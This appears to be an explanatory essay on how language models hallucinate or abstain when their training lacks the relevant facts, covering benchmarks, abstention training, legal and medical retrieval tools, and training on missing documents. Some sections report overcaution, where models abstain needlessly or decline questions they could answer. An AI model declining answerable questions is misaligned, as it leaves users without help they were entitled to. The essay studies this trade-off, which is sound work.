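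Fable 5 took the lead mainly by knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved at least partly by guessing less often. Its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A drop that large between two closely related models suggests that developers can change how often a model guesses without first closing the gaps in its knowledge.

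Among open models too, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an older model, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less. Among commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest at launch. Smith and colleagues found that larger models need fewer documents to learn a subject, but size doesn't seem to help models as much to identify what they haven't learned.

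### Law and health

When the test was launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A hospital that picked the top-ranked model overall would not have picked the strongest one for health.

The test is much less useful for comparing the fields themselves. The chart of results by field colours each field on its own scale, from the best model to the worst, so it shows which model does best on law but not whether models in general do worse on law than on health. Raw scores wouldn't show this reliably either, because the program that generated the questions kept them hard by testing them on leading models. A field that is well covered in training data could therefore end up with questions as difficult as those in a poorly covered field.

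The test's sources also limit what it can show about missing text. They are in English, and many come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. They are authoritative publications, and are unlikely to include a town code that exists only on paper or behind a login. Some of the facts tested may well be missing from a given model's training data, but nobody has separated the questions about those facts from the rest. A hallucination rate of 11% therefore can't be treated as the chance that Carbon will guess when asked about Port Ellery.

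Ordinary users also don't usually tell a chatbot that no answer is better than a wrong one. Models might guess more often without that instruction, so the scores probably overstate how well they do in everyday use.

### Medical questions with details left out

In medicine, researchers have more often tested whether models notice that a question lacks information about the patient. Missing patient information is a different problem from a gap in training data. If a doctor asks for a dose but leaves out the patient's weight, even a model trained on every medical book should ask for it.

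*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's signs and test results. For example, doctors might admit patients who have at least three points out of five, and the result of a blood test worth one point might be missing. If a patient already has three points, the missing result can't change the decision, so the model should answer. If the patient has only two, the model should respond that the decision depends on the missing result. To distinguish these cases, the model has to consider every value the missing result might take.

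Recent models reached conclusions too early in some cases and abstained needlessly in others, even though they could explain the scoring rules and did well when no information was missing. They had the medical knowledge but failed to apply it, so we can learn almost nothing about gaps in training data from these errors.

*Knowing When to Abstain*, by Machcha and colleagues, introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers altered some questions and gave others an explicit option to abstain, then measured the models' uncertainty with conformal prediction. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option to abstain increased abstention much more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

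That result is a little worrying, because a model should ideally abstain when it lacks information it needs, and the layout of the question should hardly matter. If the layout matters more, a model that abstains well on a test with an "I don't know" option may not do so in a chat window without one.

A medical test of coverage gaps would give the model every relevant detail about a patient, but ask a question whose answer depends on a fact that the training data probably lacks, such as a dose limit found only in a subscription reference. Researchers would then compare how often each model abstained on these cases with how often it abstained on cases that depend on well-covered facts.

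### How developers train abstention

The simplest approach is to train the model on examples of admitting uncertainty. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) put each training question to the model before fine-tuning it. They then added a statement to each training example, saying that the model was sure if it had answered correctly and unsure if it had not. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to express doubt about the kind of question it had answered wrongly.

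Labels marking which questions a model can answer have to come from the model being trained. A large model may easily answer a question that a small one fails, so the small model's labels would teach it to express doubt about answers it could get right. Using a large model's labels to train a small one would teach it to answer confidently even when it is likely to be wrong, which is also the problem with fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

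Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. The paper reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers.

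A small example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right three times, wrong six times and says "I don't know" once. If only right answers earn a point, the average is 0.3. Both the wrong answers and "I don't know" score zero, which is below the average, so training makes all of them less probable. With a point deducted for each error, the average is

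$$\frac{3(1)+6(-1)+1(0)}{10}=-0.3.$$

"I don't know" now scores above the average, so it becomes more probable. The probability of correct answers rises even more, because the method rewards knowledge as well as caution.

If the model is instead right seven times, wrong twice and abstains once, the average score is 0.5, and training makes "I don't know" less probable. This scoring therefore pushes the model to answer when it is usually right and to abstain when it is usually wrong. But if none of the ten answers is "I don't know", training has no abstention to reinforce. Developers may therefore need to use examples to teach the model to abstain, then use rewards to adjust how often it does so.

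### The cost in lost answers

A model that abstains more will also decline some questions it could have answered. Some of these refusals come from the training labels that mark each question as known or unknown. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, a label based on a single attempt has a 40% chance of marking the question as unknown, in which case the model learns to doubt an answer it usually gets right.

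Models trained to admit ignorance may decline questions they could answer, especially when the facts are hard to recall. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, models recalled many more of their stored facts when they could work through intermediate steps first. Training labels based on quick answers would mark many of these facts as unknown, so the model would learn to say it doesn't know things it could have recalled with a little more thought. Basing the labels on answers the model gives after reasoning should reduce this problem, though it takes more computation.

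An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough measure of the trade-off. Models answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost about 14% of their right answers this way, Grok 4 about 27% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 8%. The experiment didn't involve any training, and some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so models with well-designed training could lose fewer.

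A tenant may find a refusal easy to accept, since it only means a phone call to the town hall. A refusal is more serious for a doctor who needs an answer during an emergency, or for someone who can't afford a lawyer and has nowhere else to ask. No single penalty for wrong answers suits all of these users, which is a good reason to state the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

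### Subjects that the training left out

Developers can train a model to admit that it doesn't know only on questions whose answers they have. A developer without Port Ellery's code can't check the model's answers about it, so the model has to learn caution from other subjects and apply it to the code.

*R-Tuning* found that the ability to express doubt carried over to question sets that weren't used in training, which is somewhat encouraging. This could happen if the model learns to rely on a general internal signal of unfamiliarity, like the unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Such a signal could work for a rare disease or a small town as well as for a basketball player.

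But a model can also learn a narrower rule about when to decline. In Kazei's test, Qwen3-1.7B seemed to decline questions because of the dates in them, not because the facts were unfamiliar. A developer who looked only at its answers about recent events would have seen some useful caution and might have expected the same caution on other questions.

GPT-5.1 had the second-highest net score when AA-Omniscience was launched. Yet in Prior and colleagues' test on amended German statutes, which also invited models to abstain, ChatGPT-5.1 never abstained and got most of the questions wrong. The two tests differ in language and format, and probably also in what the model had learned. It had presumably seen the old version of many of these statutes, and a model that has learned an outdated answer may not detect a gap in its knowledge.

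A developer could test this more directly by leaving legal questions out of the abstention training and then testing the model on law. If it declined unknown legal questions roughly as often as a model whose abstention training included law, the skill would have carried over. The test should include recently changed rules and places with unusual rules, because a model can correctly decline questions about invented names and still fail on these.

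Even a model that had learned perfectly from its abstention training would have difficulty with Port Ellery. Suppose the training includes questions about 50 other towns in the state, of which 44 have the 30-day limit, and the model doesn't know any of the local rules. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, answering "30 days" every time earns an average of $0.88-0.12=0.76$ points, compared with zero for abstaining, so training would reinforce the guess. The penalty for an error would have to be above $0.88/0.12$, or about 7.3 points, for training to favor abstaining.

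## What happens when the missing material is supplied

A model relying only on its stored knowledge can at best decline to answer a question about Port Ellery's deposit rule. Retrieval could give it the ordinance. A typical system turns the question and every passage in an index into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It adds these to the prompt, and the model answers using both the passages and what it learned in training. This often helps a great deal, but the original gap can come back at almost every step.

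### How the gap can come back

Retrieval can only find what someone has put in the index. If Port Ellery keeps its code on paper, the code will be missing from the index for the same reason it was missing from the training data. If the code is behind a login, a web search might return its title and a one-line summary, but not the section on deposits.

A search can also miss a document that is in the index. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned a real opinion by a different judge, probably because the text contained the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther. Another tool, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, found documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although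 the question was about negligence.

A search could easily pick a rule that doesn't apply because its wording is similar to the one that does. Port Ellery's old and new ordinances might differ only in the number of days, and the next town's might be almost identical too. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

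A model can misread a document even when it is the right one. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training over the supplied text if it has seen much more about a general rule than about the exception. Such a model could give the tenant "30 days" even with the 21-day ordinance in its prompt. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which describes tests on BBC News reports in six languages, points out that a model can't extract facts from a document if it wasn't well trained in the document's language.

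### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hold much of the legal material that crawlers can't reach. Both companies sell AI tools that retrieve from it, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested these tools on 202 questions. They had registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Some were bar exam problems, and others involved disagreements between courts, recently changed law or false premises.

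An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The table shows the results in per cent. The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to the hallucinated answers. A hallucinated answer could have more than one cause.

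| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Source didn't apply | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 47 | 38 | 28 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 23 | 61 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 17 | 34 | 34 | 49 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucinated answer on about 8% of all 202 questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. So Westlaw's tool did worse than Lexis+ AI mainly because it misread documents more often. It also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

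Most of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete because its index was too small. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases or statutes. An incomplete answer is much better than a made-up one, but nearly half of the tool's complete answers contained a hallucination.

The researchers partly guessed at the causes, because they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates don't show how often lawyers got wrong answers in ordinary work.

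These results are now dated. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products appear to be older versions. Still, the study by Magesh and colleagues, published in a law journal in 2025, showed that having the missing material wasn't enough to prevent errors at the time. In medicine, the comparison in which general models outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool suggests the same, though critics disputed its methods.

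### General models with web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models with and without web search. Its questions cover law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and most of the legal ones come from Magesh and colleagues' set. Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite a source for its factual claims. Another model then checks a sample of these claims, reading the full source where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

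The table shows the share of claims that were hallucinated, in per cent. For programming, it shows the share of whole responses.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

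Search helped most with medical guidelines and research papers, where the models had been very bad at citing details from memory. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law at all. The two-point rise is probably noise, since changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned moved its legal score by as much as eight points. Perhaps search didn't help because many of the legal questions concern well-known doctrine that the model had already learned, so its errors came from applying or citing the law badly.

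For research papers, Fan and colleagues also counted wrong or nonexistent sources separately from claims that the cited source didn't support. Search cut the rate of wrong or nonexistent sources from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Unsupported claims remained far more common, although they fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

They think this is partly because many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Titles and abstracts are repeated all over the web, but the details are usually only in the full text. Much of the law is also in PDFs, so a model could find Port Ellery's code, cite it correctly and still make up the deadline.

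The medical guidelines in this test were free online before 2023, so the test can't show how well search works when the answer is in a subscription reference. The automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.0% of verdicts about whether a source was right, but only 87.9% of those about whether it supported the claim. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

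Two other findings matter for anyone using a chatbot with search. Later in a conversation, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in their first answer, apparently because they were relying on their own earlier text. In a separate test of short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but to guess about real, obscure ones. A chatbot that decides for itself when to search may therefore fail to search for the half-familiar subjects where it most needs to.

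### When the documents cover only part of the question

Retrieved documents often answer only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot on this in November, reported in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the documents cover only the first two. The model should answer those two and leave the third unanswered.

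There were five such questions, each with six versions of the reference material, making 30 cases. Some versions invited a wrong inference. One stated that a visa holder had paid the health surcharge and that family members had the same entitlement to the National Health Service. It didn't state what the entitlement was, but a reader might easily conclude that healthcare was free for all of them.

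Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. Their instructions at first said only that they were an advisory assistant and that this was their reference material. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question. Another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. The table shows the results in per cent.

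| Result | Haiku, before | Haiku, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about an uncovered part | 71 | 0 | 90 | 6 |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25 | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Failed to answer a covered part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

A one-sentence instruction almost eliminated the gap-filling, so the models were able to avoid it, and the 71% and 90% figures measure only their default behavior. Those figures also count unsupported claims that were true, so they aren't error rates. A company that builds a chatbot on its own documents should include a similar instruction, though the one tested made Llama's answers slightly too cautious.

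That doesn't mean an instruction can fix coverage gaps in general, because the model had a short text in its prompt and only needed to check whether it contained the answer. Without documents, the model would have to judge what it had learned in training, which is much harder. In Prior and colleagues' test without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, despite a similar instruction.

Most of the errors that remained after the instruction overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5. The same kind of error could lose Port Ellery's tenant money. If the retrieved page says that landlords "usually" have 30 days, "usually" is the only hint that the town might have its own limit.

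These errors are also hard to count. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the same answers, it found added claims in 17% of covered parts after the instruction for Haiku, up from the first judge's 2%, and in 19% for Llama, up from 8%. The shares for uncovered parts rose only to 2% and 9%, so the main result still holds. But there were just 30 cases, all written by one person, and both judges were Claude models.

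There is some evidence that newer models also resist this kind of invention in long documents. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) asked models for a figure that the document didn't contain. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. This is a commercial analyst's test with 204 questions, so small differences between models don't mean much.

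### Checking whether a case supports a claim

A tool could reduce errors by having a second model check each citation against its source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well models do this. They produced 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, written like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that…)". The decision supported a quarter of the claims and contradicted half, and the remaining quarter added something plausible that it didn't contain. Seven models received the full decision and had to sort the claims.

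The models were right between 81% and 97% of the time. They accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims whose content was absent. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of that difference, since it accepted nearly half of the claims whose content was absent. Without it, the average for those claims is 9.9%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted ones.

The hardest absent claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision had not cited. Llama caught 24% of these, while the other models caught between 73% and 95%. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, but it may have had an advantage because it had also extracted the real examples that guided the writing of the claims.

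Some of the errors arose because the models drew on stored knowledge instead of relying only on the text supplied. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law without describing the offence. Most of the models accepted a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The claim was true, because that is the offence the section covers, but the models had supplied this from memory. A lawyer might not mind in this case, but relying on memory is dangerous when the remembered law is out of date or comes from another state.

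An imperfect checker is still useful. Suppose a tool produces 100 citations, and ten of them add something the case doesn't contain. At the average rates in this test, a checker would catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two of the other 90. Using several models would probably help more, since only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven. But a checker can only compare a claim with the document it receives, so it would accept "30 days" if the tool had retrieved Port Ellery's old ordinance.

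### Adding the documents to training instead

The alternative to retrieval is to train the model on the missing documents. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports they had confirmed were missing from OLMo-2's training data. They wanted to know whether a model learns more from the documents themselves or from "auxiliary views", which present the same knowledge in a different form. For each document, GPT-5-mini wrote a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

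In the version closest to ordinary training, they resumed OLMo-2 7B's original training run for 100 steps and inserted the new material at every step. Each condition had the same total amount of text about the documents. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model then answered correctly. The last column covers questions whose answers the model had to infer from facts in the document.

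| Material added | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Repeating the original documents at all 100 steps raised the score on stated facts by only three points. Auxiliary views helped much more, even though they contained the exact answers less often. Their advantage grew with model size, from almost nothing at 1 billion parameters up to 32 billion, the largest size Lee and colleagues tested. It didn't depend on a strong model writing the views.

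This suggests that adding one copy of Port Ellery's ordinance to the next training corpus would do very little. The model would learn the rule better if the corpus also included a tenants' guide, a council FAQ and a few forum answers that all gave the 21 days. This may also be part of why models know famous laws so well, since so much has been written to explain them. The explanations have to be right, though, because the model could also learn from a law firm's blog that says "about a month" instead of 21 days.

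The experiment didn't test retrieval, so it can't show directly whether training or retrieval works better. But even the best-trained model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions on stated facts, and a model with the document in its prompt would probably answer most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a 70-billion-parameter model, trained further on encyclopedia-style documents with elaborate rewriting, recalled only 62.7% of the facts.

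Retrieval is also easier to update when rules change. When Port Ellery amends its ordinance, someone can replace one document in the index that afternoon. A developer who relies on training has to write new explanations and train the model again, and the model may still give the old number.
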